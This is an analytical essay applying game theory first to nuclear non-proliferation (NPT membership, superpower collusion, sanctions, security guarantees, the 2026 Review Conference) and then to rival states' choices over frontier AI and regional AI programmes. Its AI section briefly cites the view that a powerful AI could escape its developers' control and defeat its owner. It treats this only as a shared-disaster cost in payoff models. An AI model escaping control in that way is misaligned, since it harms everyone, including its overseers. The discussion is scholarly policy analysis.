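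To test the model, Verdier followed 157 countries and estimated how quickly those outside the NPT ratified it. The table gives the main results, comparing otherwise similar countries.

| Feature of the country or period | Difference in the rate of joining |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with a neighbour | 41% lower |
| American or Soviet security guarantee, other than through the Rio Pact | 71% higher |
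| Membership of the Rio Pact, which links the United States and Latin America | 57% lower |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | 35% lower |
| The years 1991–2002 | 131% higher |

These results fit the model, in which intense rivals and states that can easily afford a bomb are harder to recruit. But the effects of rivalry and guarantees are statistically significant only when Verdier treats the Rio Pact separately, and he has no ready explanation for why the pact's members were slow to join. One possible reason is that Latin American governments already had a regional ban, the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

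States also joined somewhat sooner if their neighbours had ratified, though this result is only weakly significant. Verdier expected it because no state wants to disarm alone. In the model, however, a state gains *z* − *c* by building whether or not its neighbour joins, so the neighbour's decision should make no difference. If the result is real, an assurance game explains it better. Neighbours may also have ratified together because a superpower pressed them at the same time.

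Verdier's test is about joining the treaty, which is different from abstaining from nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and North Korea each joined and then worked on a bomb.

### Superpower collusion and the threat of sanctions

Verdier does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union would act as one buyer during the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that each had learned that allies with bombs were harder to manage. France pulled away from NATO, and China quarrelled with the Soviet Union. Each superpower was then willing to restrain its own allies, provided the other did not take advantage by arming its allies. They cooperated to prevent this and to share the burden of coercing states that still wanted a bomb.

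Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could coerce only a few states, so most had to comply willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. Their evidence comes from records of the Nonproliferation Treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

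Coercion can also reassure. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of scholars' reviews, Hal Brands highlights the argument that states hold back because they expect the great powers to stop others from getting ahead. A government can then expect its neighbour to remain without nuclear weapons even if it doesn't trust the neighbour's intentions.

In the same collection, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that troublesome allies caused the collusion. He thinks Soviet leaders worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers had to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. Julia Macdonald asks who will do the enforcing now that the Cold War is over, and whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

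Sanctions may have prevented weapons programmes that never appear in the historical record. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by Nicholas Miller, argues that American sanctions rarely stop a programme once it has begun but deter many states from starting one. After Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States had much to lose and held back. Only isolated governments, which were best able to endure sanctions, went ahead. Sanctions therefore appear to fail nearly always if one counts only those that the United States imposed.

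Miller supports this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the following decades. The timing fits Miller's argument, but the NPT was also gaining members and suppliers were tightening their rules. The states most vulnerable to American sanctions were often also under American protection, so it is hard to tell whether they held back because they feared sanctions or because they had less need of a bomb.

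Threats of sanctions work only if a state believes that giving up its programme will spare it. Miller (2019) therefore recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief. Libya is a discouraging example for other governments, because Muammar Gaddafi gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, credit American pressure with helping to keep proliferation slow since 1945 but argue that this pressure is becoming less effective.

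### Protection instead of a bomb

Security guarantees work by lowering *l*, even if the rival already has a bomb. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines statistics on many countries with a study of South Korea, and finds that guarantees significantly reduce states' tendency to seek the bomb. Verdier's comparison of neighbouring Norway and Sweden suggests the same. Norway, a NATO member, ruled out nuclear weapons, while Sweden, then outside the alliance, kept a weapons programme until 1972.

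Several states sought the bomb despite American protection. An article from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, notes that Britain and France built bombs although they had excellent guarantees, and attributes this to a desire for great-power status. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) reports that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all took steps towards nuclear weapons while the United States was promising to defend them.

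These cases are weaker evidence against guarantees than they seem. Britain decided to build its bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed. France doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and South Korea started its programme after American troops began to leave. A guarantee that an ally doubts lowers *l* only a little. An ally may also worry that its protector is too willing to use nuclear weapons. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* uses a survey experiment in Britain to study this possibility.

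Doubts about American protection seem to make a national bomb more attractive. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for acquiring one on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.18 when they imagined the United States threatening to abandon their country unless it spent more on defence, and to 2.35 when they imagined unconditional abandonment, but it still indicated opposition. The survey measured opinions about imagined events, and governments facing real abandonment might react more strongly.

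Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons without receiving a guarantee of this kind. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its long-range warheads were in Ukraine, though Russia controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and joined the NPT in 1994. In return it received money, reactor fuel and the Budapest Memorandum, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to attack it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

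In *Security Assurances*, Knopf (2010) distinguishes alliance commitments from the assurances that nuclear powers give other NPT members. A nuclear power gives a "negative" assurance when it promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a state, and a "positive" one when it promises to help a state that faces such a threat or attack. The Budapest Memorandum committed its signatories to take a nuclear threat against Ukraine to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but it did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine.

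Verdier attributes Ukraine's restraint mainly to American mediation and money. Reassurance from an unarmed rival cannot explain it, because the rival Ukraine feared was Russia, which had nuclear weapons. To keep the warheads, Ukraine would first have had to gain control of them and learn to maintain them while both Russia and the United States tried to stop it. That weakens the common view that the invasion proves Ukraine should have kept them. Still, the invasion shows other governments how little a written promise may be worth without an ally behind it.

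By early 2026 some NATO members were looking for alternatives to American protection. *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm* (Hultman, Andersson Sundén and Norris) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had discussed a shared French-German nuclear umbrella and that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had held talks with France and Britain. Finland planned to lift its ban on hosting nuclear weapons, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, indicated that his country might consider getting its own. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friends of the United States where there is some public debate about getting nuclear weapons.

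No unarmed neighbour of Poland or Germany had started a weapons programme. Russia had become more threatening, but it had long been a nuclear power. Doubt about the United States was new, so the protection explanation fits these debates better than the explanation based on neighbours. Most of these governments were also looking for a new protector, as we would expect if they preferred protection to a bomb of their own.

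Dalton argues that building nuclear weapons would make allies less safe. A state that starts a programme is vulnerable for years to sabotage, sanctions or attack, perhaps until it has 100 or more weapons that could survive a strike. China has already punished South Korea and Japan economically for much smaller offences. These dangers raise *c*, and may explain why doubts about American protection had led more often to speeches than to weapons programmes.

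### Leaders, coalitions and norms

Sagan offers two alternatives to the security model, one attributing nuclear decisions to domestic politics and the other to shared ideas about acceptable behaviour. In the domestic model, scientists, officers and politicians who would benefit from a nuclear programme form a coalition and use foreign threats to win support for it. India's 1974 explosion fits this model, but China's bomb had strengthened the case of the Indian scientists who promoted the explosion, so domestic politics and outside threats are hard to separate.

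In the norms model, governments care about what having a bomb would signify. In the 1960s a bomb could mark France as a great power, but by the 1990s the NPT had made a country that built one look like an outcast. Sagan thought this helped persuade Ukraine, which wanted to join the West, to give up its warheads.

Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), explains why some domestic coalitions want the bomb and others do not. Leaders who rely on exporters and foreign investors avoid a programme that would alarm trading partners, while those who rely on protected industries, the army and nationalist voters have less to lose. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich through exports and stopped short of building the bomb, whereas Iraq and Libya, with more closed economies, pursued one. But the three Asian exporters also depended on American protection and were vulnerable to American sanctions,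 and India tested bombs in 1998 while it was opening its economy.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that the leaders who decide to build a bomb see their nation as locked in conflict with an enemy and as that enemy's equal or superior. They feel an urgent need for the bomb out of fear, and are proud enough to think they can build it. Such leaders are rare, which would explain why so few states have built bombs. Hymans measures these attitudes partly by analysing speeches, and finds them in India's Vajpayee but not in Argentina's leaders. But a leader with a dangerous neighbour will talk more about enemies, so the speeches may partly reflect the threat.

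Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) argues that the NPT changed what governments wanted. Some came to believe that responsible states do not build nuclear weapons, while others conformed because they cared about their reputation. This is difficult to test, since a government that abstains out of fear of sanctions can present its choice as a matter of principle. In Verdier's data, the remaining countries did not become more likely to join the treaty as membership grew, which gives little support to one simple version of the idea.

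Recent events in Europe offer some evidence on how well norms survive a threat. Hultman and colleagues note that in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing security. All five stayed in the NPT. Either the norm against nuclear weapons is stronger, or building a bomb would have cost them far more than laying mines. Hultman and colleagues also cite research showing that norms weaken when states challenge them and nobody punishes violations. Norms may therefore depend partly on outside pressure, even though the two are treated as competing explanations for restraint.

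The simplest rival explanation is that most states never wanted the bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Lack of interest probably explains the restraint of most NPT members, which have no enemy or ambition that would justify the expense. It cannot explain why Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan started programmes and then stopped. Reassurance may still matter even when a state does not want a bomb. Fonseca's navy was secretly developing centrifuges at the time, and Brazil might have felt more threatened if Argentina had been building a bomb.

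### Do disarmament promises matter?

Under Sagan's security model, the five nuclear-weapon states' promise to disarm should make little difference to states that abstain from nuclear weapons. The 2026 NPT Review Conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, is a useful test because all five worked to weaken that promise. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how these states removed specific commitments from successive drafts of the final document.

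According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft no longer called disarmament urgent. It also dropped the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not let the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the US-Russian New START treaty had expired in February, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

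Yet the conference broke down mainly over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked, each over a single regional issue. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, adds that the conference had never before failed three times in a row.

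The breakdown gives the security model some support, since particular conflicts divided governments more than the failure to disarm did. But the conference's president never put the final draft to a decision, so we do not know whether non-nuclear-weapon states would have accepted its weak language on disarmament. Ireland, also speaking for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, criticised the nuclear-weapon states for being inflexible.

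Some of the governments that press hardest for disarmament, such as Ireland and New Zealand, are among the least likely to build a bomb. Countries where people are debating whether to build one, such as Poland and South Korea, tend to want stronger protection. Verdier argues that a security guarantee would not be credible if the guarantor were seriously disarming. Deep cuts to the American nuclear arsenal could therefore please most NPT members but give a few allies a new reason to want their own weapons.

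Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they neglected their own promises, they should not assume others would keep theirs. The harm might come gradually, without any state starting a weapons programme. Governments that feel cheated could refuse stronger inspections or stop supporting sanctions, which would make it easier for others to break the rules. A few months is too short to see such effects.

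The conference was also a bad sign for the superpower cooperation that Coe and Vaynman describe. The five nuclear-weapon states cooperated to protect their own arsenals, but Russia pushed to remove text on North Korea's weapons, and Russia and China joined Iran in blocking a procedural agreement to strengthen future reviews. In 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union had put aside their differences to help a review conference reach consensus.

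### How the explanations fit together

These explanations can all be partly right, because they change different numbers in the payoff table. Suppose two rivals begin in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with *g* at 5, *l* at 10 and *c* at 3. If the great powers threaten to impose sanctions worth 3 on any state that builds, *c* rises to 6. Building alone is then worse for a state than mutual restraint, so the rivals are in an assurance game. Each must still be at least 80% sure of the other's restraint before it abstains. If an ally's protection then lowers *l* to 7, the threshold falls to 50%, and inspections may give the rivals that much confidence. Domestic politics and norms can have similar effects. A coalition of exporters raises *c*, and a leader who sees no prestige in a bomb has a lower *g*.

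In this example, restraint depends on both the sanctions and the reassurance. Without the sanctions, the rivals return to a prisoner's dilemma, and if they don't trust each other enough, each builds out of fear. The restraint therefore can't be divided into a share caused by sanctions and a share caused by reassurance. But if stronger protection lowered *l* below 6, a state would abstain whatever its neighbour did, and reassurance would become unnecessary.

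Statistical studies are more likely to detect the effects of guarantees and sanctions than the effects of inspections. Guarantees and dependence on the United States vary greatly between countries, while nearly every NPT member has accepted safeguards of some kind. A study comparing members could find that guarantees matter and inspections don't, even if both were necessary.

Better evidence would come from cases where only one condition changed. The table shows which explanation each change would support if the state then moved towards a bomb.

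| What changes | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Inspectors lose access to an unarmed rival's plants | Reassurance |
| The great powers stop threatening sanctions | Outside pressure |
| An ally withdraws its protection | Security guarantees |
| A nationalist leader or an inward-looking coalition takes power | Domestic politics |
| Other states break the rules without losing their standing | Norms |

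South Korea's programme of the early 1970s comes close to a clean test of how protection affects restraint, because the United States withdrew troops while North Korea still had no bomb. We have fewer good tests of reassurance. Inspectors have been unable to check Iran's bombed sites since 2025, but two wars have also changed its neighbours' fear of it and their trust in the United States. If Saudi Arabia started a weapons programme now, we would need records of its leaders' private discussions to learn whether they acted because they could no longer see what Iran was doing, because they doubted American protection, or because they had always wanted a bomb.

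## Do rival states face the same choice over frontier AI?

Two rivals deciding whether to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, face a choice much like the one over building a bomb. Each may fear being left behind, and each might hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. But the payoffs differ for two reasons. A model that helps an army can also be used to write software and look for new drugs, while a bomb has no civilian use. Some researchers also think that a powerful enough AI system could escape its developers' control and harm everyone, including the state that built it.

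### Adding civilian value and a shared disaster

Let *u* be the civilian value a state gets from building, whatever its rival does. Let *r* be the probability that a builder causes a disaster, and *H* the cost of that disaster to each side. As before, *c* is the cost of building, *g* the gain from being the only one to build, and *l* the loss from being the only one not to. If both build, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − (1 − *r*)², or 2*r* − *r*². A second disaster is assumed to add no further cost.

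| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0 | −*l* − *rH* |
| **State builds** | *u* + *g* − *c* − *rH* | *u* − *c* − (2*r* − *r*²)*H* |

As an illustration, suppose *c* is 3, *u* is 4, *g* is 5, *l* is 10 and *r* is 0.1. These numbers are invented, and only *H* is left open. Building alone is then worth 6 − 0.1*H*, being the only one not to build is worth −10 − 0.1*H*, and mutual building is worth 1 − 0.19*H*. Three comparisons decide which game the rivals are in:

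- Both prefer mutual building to mutual restraint if 1 − 0.19*H* > 0, so *H* must be below about 5.
- If the rival restrains itself, building is better when 6 − 0.1*H* > 0, so *H* must be below 60.
- If the rival builds, building is better when 1 − 0.19*H* > −10 − 0.1*H*. This simplifies to 0.09*H* < 11, so *H* must be below about 122.

| Cost of a disaster, *H* | Best choice for each state | Game |
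|---|---|---|
| Below about 5 | Build, and both are glad that both did | No collective-action problem |
| About 5 to 60 | Build, though both would prefer that neither did | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60 to about 122 | Do what the rival does | Assurance game |
| Above about 122 | Restrain, whatever the rival does | No wish to build |

If AI carries no shared danger, these rivals have no collective-action problem, because each gains more from the technology than it spends. Reassurance matters only in the third row, where a disaster is at least six times as bad as being left behind. The probability of disaster matters as much as its severity. If both governments put *r* at 1% instead of 10%, they face an assurance game only if *H* is at least 600.

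The loss from being left behind, *l*, does not affect where the prisoner's dilemma ends. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes the same point about a similar model. But as with the bomb, a larger *l* raises the trust that an assurance game requires. With *H* at 80, the required trust is 66% if *l* is 10 and 98% if *l* is 100.

Two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts *H* at 100 and the other at 30. The less worried government builds whatever its rival does. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did, but it expects the rival to build, so it builds too. Only a government that put *H* above 122 would hold back alone.

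### When a state that is behind still races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. "Enmity" between teams ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

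Suppose that dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in ability, and that no team knows its own ability or anyone else's. At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. If they instead learn each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

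Nobody in this model can decline to build, and a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the second assumption. Their two states are trying to develop superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each either races or pauses, and four variables determine what it should do:

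- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. A *C* of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the more capable state wins. When uncertainty is low, even a small lead is nearly decisive.

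Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races moves faster but that there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has no such risk. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The surveys make 15% a defensible guess, but they concern advanced AI in general and do not estimate how much a pause would reduce the danger.

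The model has four possible outcomes. The table gives the range of *C* for each, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix with *W* set to 1 and uncertainty set low (0.1 on the paper's scale).

| Outcome | What the states do | States are level | Capability gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each does what it expects the other to do | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
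| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Trust is the same assurance game as before. Subversion has no counterpart in the earlier examples because the rivals in them were equals. With a gap of 0.2, the trailing state has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and 38% if it alone races. The better odds outweigh the added danger when *C* is 2, so it races, but they don't when *C* is 4.

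If the leader races too, the laggard keeps racing unless *C* is above about 16. Its own caution then protects it much less, since the leader may cause the disaster anyway. So in this model a leader that pauses makes its rival more willing to pause, although many opponents of a pause expect the reverse. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The model supports that worry only when *C* is too low for the laggard to pause too.

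A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7 and neither state is ahead, mutual restraint becomes possible at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

A "pause" here is also a milder restraint than giving up the bomb. If both states pause, one of them still wins, but safely, so the leader keeps most of its chance of the prize. By contrast, if two rivals honour the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), neither gets a bomb. An indefinite ban would require the leader to give up much more than a pause would, and the model does not show that the leader would accept one.

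Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving, because governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite opinion polls, a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so official concern has not risen steadily. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to look elsewhere for evidence of what governments believe, though it does not affect the algebra.

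### Why the models disagree

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) a prisoner's dilemma. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. In their formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's. Making a system safer slows it down, so a state that takes care while its rival races becomes less secure. Both states therefore cut safety to the minimum.

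Suppose racing adds one unit of capability. A state gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, and loses *ψ* if its rival races. If *ψ* is 2, each state ends up with −1 when both race, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *ψ* is 0.5, each ends up with 0.5 and is better off than if neither had raced. The states therefore face a dilemma only if each minds its rival's progress more than it values its own, or if racing harms both in some further way. Catalini and colleagues discuss one such harm, the danger from badly controlled AI, but leave it out of the formula, reasoning that governments see defeat by a rival as immediate and loss of control as a problem for later.

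Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, focus on that danger and conclude that rival states face an assurance game. They start from a claim made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival that saw superintelligence coming might attack first. An AI able to defeat a superpower could also defeat its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that wants above all to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

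In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither builds and 1 if both do. If only one builds, their argument requires that the builder gets 2 and the other state gets 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too, so they think even quite imperfect verification would be enough.

In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, even though it is 80% sure that China will hold back, because it would need to be more than 90% sure to hold back itself. This threshold is higher than in the payoff table because the example assumes that building first removes the threat from China, whereas in the table a state that builds alone does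 badly anyway.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, shows that one model can produce both games. Two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Speeding up is then worth 20% of the 60-point difference, or 12. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared danger lowers each one's payoff by less than 12, and in an assurance game if it lowers it by more.

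Abraham and colleagues also consider what countries earn before AGI arrives. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, and the faster pace earns a country 1 more per round until then. The shared danger must then exceed 21, instead of 12, before both countries can settle on the slower pace. Commercial success therefore makes restraint harder even if it brings no military advantage.

Much of the disagreement is about what a state would gain by winning. In the extended example, suppose superintelligence is decisive and *l* rises to 100. If *g* stays at 5, because neither government wants to dominate the other, the prisoner's dilemma still ends when *H* reaches 60. If *g* also rises to 100, it continues until *H* reaches 1,010. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security, not conquest, which keeps *g* low. Yet they quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,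 calling for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which a rival could reasonably take as a sign that *g* is large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning would allow complete domination. If it wouldn't, both *g* and *l* are smaller than advocates of racing suppose.

The models also differ on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that one fast developer is enough to cause all the shared harm, so a country whose rival is already racing has no reason to hold back, however terrible the disaster would be. In the extended example, each builder adds its own risk, so a sufficiently worried state stops even if its rival doesn't.

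Rival states can race to build frontier AI even when each expects to end up worse off, because letting the other win looks worse still. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation the "suicide region". In the extended example with *H* at 50, mutual building is worth −8.5 and being left behind is worth −15. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That conclusion follows in a prisoner's dilemma. With *H* at 80, both states would still build if they distrusted each other, but a pause could hold if each believed the other would keep to it.

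The danger and the prize are inputs to every one of these models, so the algebra cannot show which game the United States and China are in. That depends on how large the two governments think the danger and the prize are.

### Most regional rivals cannot reach the frontier

The models have two players because very few states could build the most advanced systems. American companies lead and Chinese ones follow closely. Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and South Korea do not face the choice that Roussel and colleagues describe, but they can use what the leaders build.

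Rival states can rent frontier AI. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $10 per million it produces. States can also download the model, because Moonshot published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on 4 November 2026. Anyone with enough suitable chips can run such an "open-weight" model without Moonshot's permission.

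According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both measures compare publicly available models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best unreleased systems.

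For a regional power, adopting a model like this is very different from building a bomb. The cost is low and the civilian value is high. Any military lead is short, because a neighbour can download the same file. And a state that runs an existing model adds little to the risk that someone will lose control of a more powerful one. In the extended example, let *c* be 1, *u* 4, *g* and *l* both 1, and *r* one in a thousand. Adoption is then each state's best choice unless *H* is about 4,000 or more. If *H* is below about 1,500, both neighbours are better off if both adopt than if neither does, so they have no collective-action problem. Between about 1,500 and 4,000, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier numbers, the dilemma began at an *H* of only about 5.

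That could change for particular uses. Two neighbours might both be better off without AI-guided drones or automated cyberattacks and still be afraid to give them up alone. But they could reach an agreement on those weapons and still keep the models.

### What regional rivals are building

Saudi Arabia has one of the most ambitious AI programmes outside the United States and China. Its national AI company, Humain, is developing an Arabic model called ALLaM. It also plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026) reports that the state oil company took 49% of Humain in November, while the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund kept control.

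Much of the technology comes from abroad. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes work with a Chinese developer while the kingdom was also seeking large American partnerships. In July Humain agreed to develop models with the Canadian company Cohere, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* adds that Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing for Cohere's next models. Fifty megawatts is under 2% of the 2030 target, so most of the planned capacity must be for other customers or Humain itself.

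The United Arab Emirates started earlier. A government institute in Abu Dhabi released its first Falcon models in 2023, and in 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus there. Qatar has a $20 billion infrastructure partnership. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes Gulf governments using Chinese networks and data centres while the United States offers advanced chips to draw them away.

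In the nuclear bargain that Coe and Vaynman describe, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep bombs from their own allies. The United States and China are instead competing to supply AI to the same Gulf states, so neither can easily ask those states for restraint without losing customers to the other.

The rivalries in AI also differ from the nuclear ones. Saudi leaders have said they would match an Iranian bomb, but their closest regional competitor in AI is the Emirates, and they do not expect an Emirati invasion. Iran can download open-weight models, but American sanctions make it hard to buy the chips to run them on a large scale.

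Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, gives economic reasons for the programme, saying in *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026) that the kingdom plans to transform its economy and become a global leader in AI. A plan to replace oil income would make sense whatever Iran or the Emirates did, so it belongs under *u* in the payoff table. But a company executive is a poor source on a government's military fears, and would have good commercial reasons not to mention them.

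South Korea and Japan also want models of their own. In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to build national models as part of a plan to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Japan's economy ministry has paid for computing time for domestic developers since 2024, and a 2025 law promotes AI research and use. South Korea's goal is set by comparison with the United States and China, and would be a strange response to North Korea. It does not rule out military motives, and both countries have such motives for using AI in their armed forces.

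India comes closest to reacting to a rival. Its government approved a national AI programme, worth about $1.25 billion, in March 2024. In January 2025, days after a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the country would have its own model within about ten months. The timing suggests that China's success at least hurried the decision. As with India's nuclear test of 1974, a rival's achievement may have strengthened the case for something officials and scientists already wanted.

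One result is a pair of models from the Indian company Sarvam, which Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists among the open-weight releases of March. Because Sarvam published the weights, Pakistan can use them too, whereas no government would give its rival the design of a bomb. Pakistan's AI policy, which its cabinet approved in July 2025, concentrates on training people and spreading the use of AI. Developing a frontier model is well beyond the country's present means.

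These programmes have public aims such as growth, models that work well in local languages, and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Argentina and Brazil also wanted technological independence when they developed uranium enrichment. A state could have any of these aims without a hostile neighbour, but governments do not always publish their military reasons. To show that a programme was a reaction to a rival's, we would need evidence that officials would have spent less if the rival had.

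### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

Because AI has civilian value, states would give up much more by restraining AI in general than by forgoing bombs. Under the NPT, a state can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations. Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail, since armies and businesses use the same systems, and propose banning only the development of superintelligence. States would keep the AI they already have. If that lowered *u* from 4 to 0 in the extended example, the prisoner's dilemma would end at an *H* of 20 instead of 60. But superintelligence is expected to bring new medicines and faster economic growth, so a government may not agree that it has no civilian value.

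A ban also needs a line that both sides can recognise. Nuclear inspectors work with agreed quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and a nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that superintelligence has no agreed definition. On the index Raschka uses, the leading model scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, but no one knows what score would make a model decisive in war or impossible to control. If AI improves gradually, there may be no such threshold. Katzke and Futerman note that rivals could then keep up with each other and no state would gain a decisive advantage, so falling slightly behind would matter least in the case where a line is hardest to draw.

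Followers in AI catch up in months, whereas Pakistan needed more than a decade after Bhutto's meeting of January 1972 to be able to assemble a bomb. If a rival can match a model within three months, both *g* and *l* should be small, unless three months is long enough to do something irreversible with the lead. Raschka measures when open-weight models reach a score, not how their developers did it, so the gap could widen if the leaders published less or kept their best systems to themselves. Fast copying also makes restraint more fragile, because one company that publishes its weights supplies every regional rival at once, while A. Q. Khan had to deliver centrifuge parts to one customer at a time.

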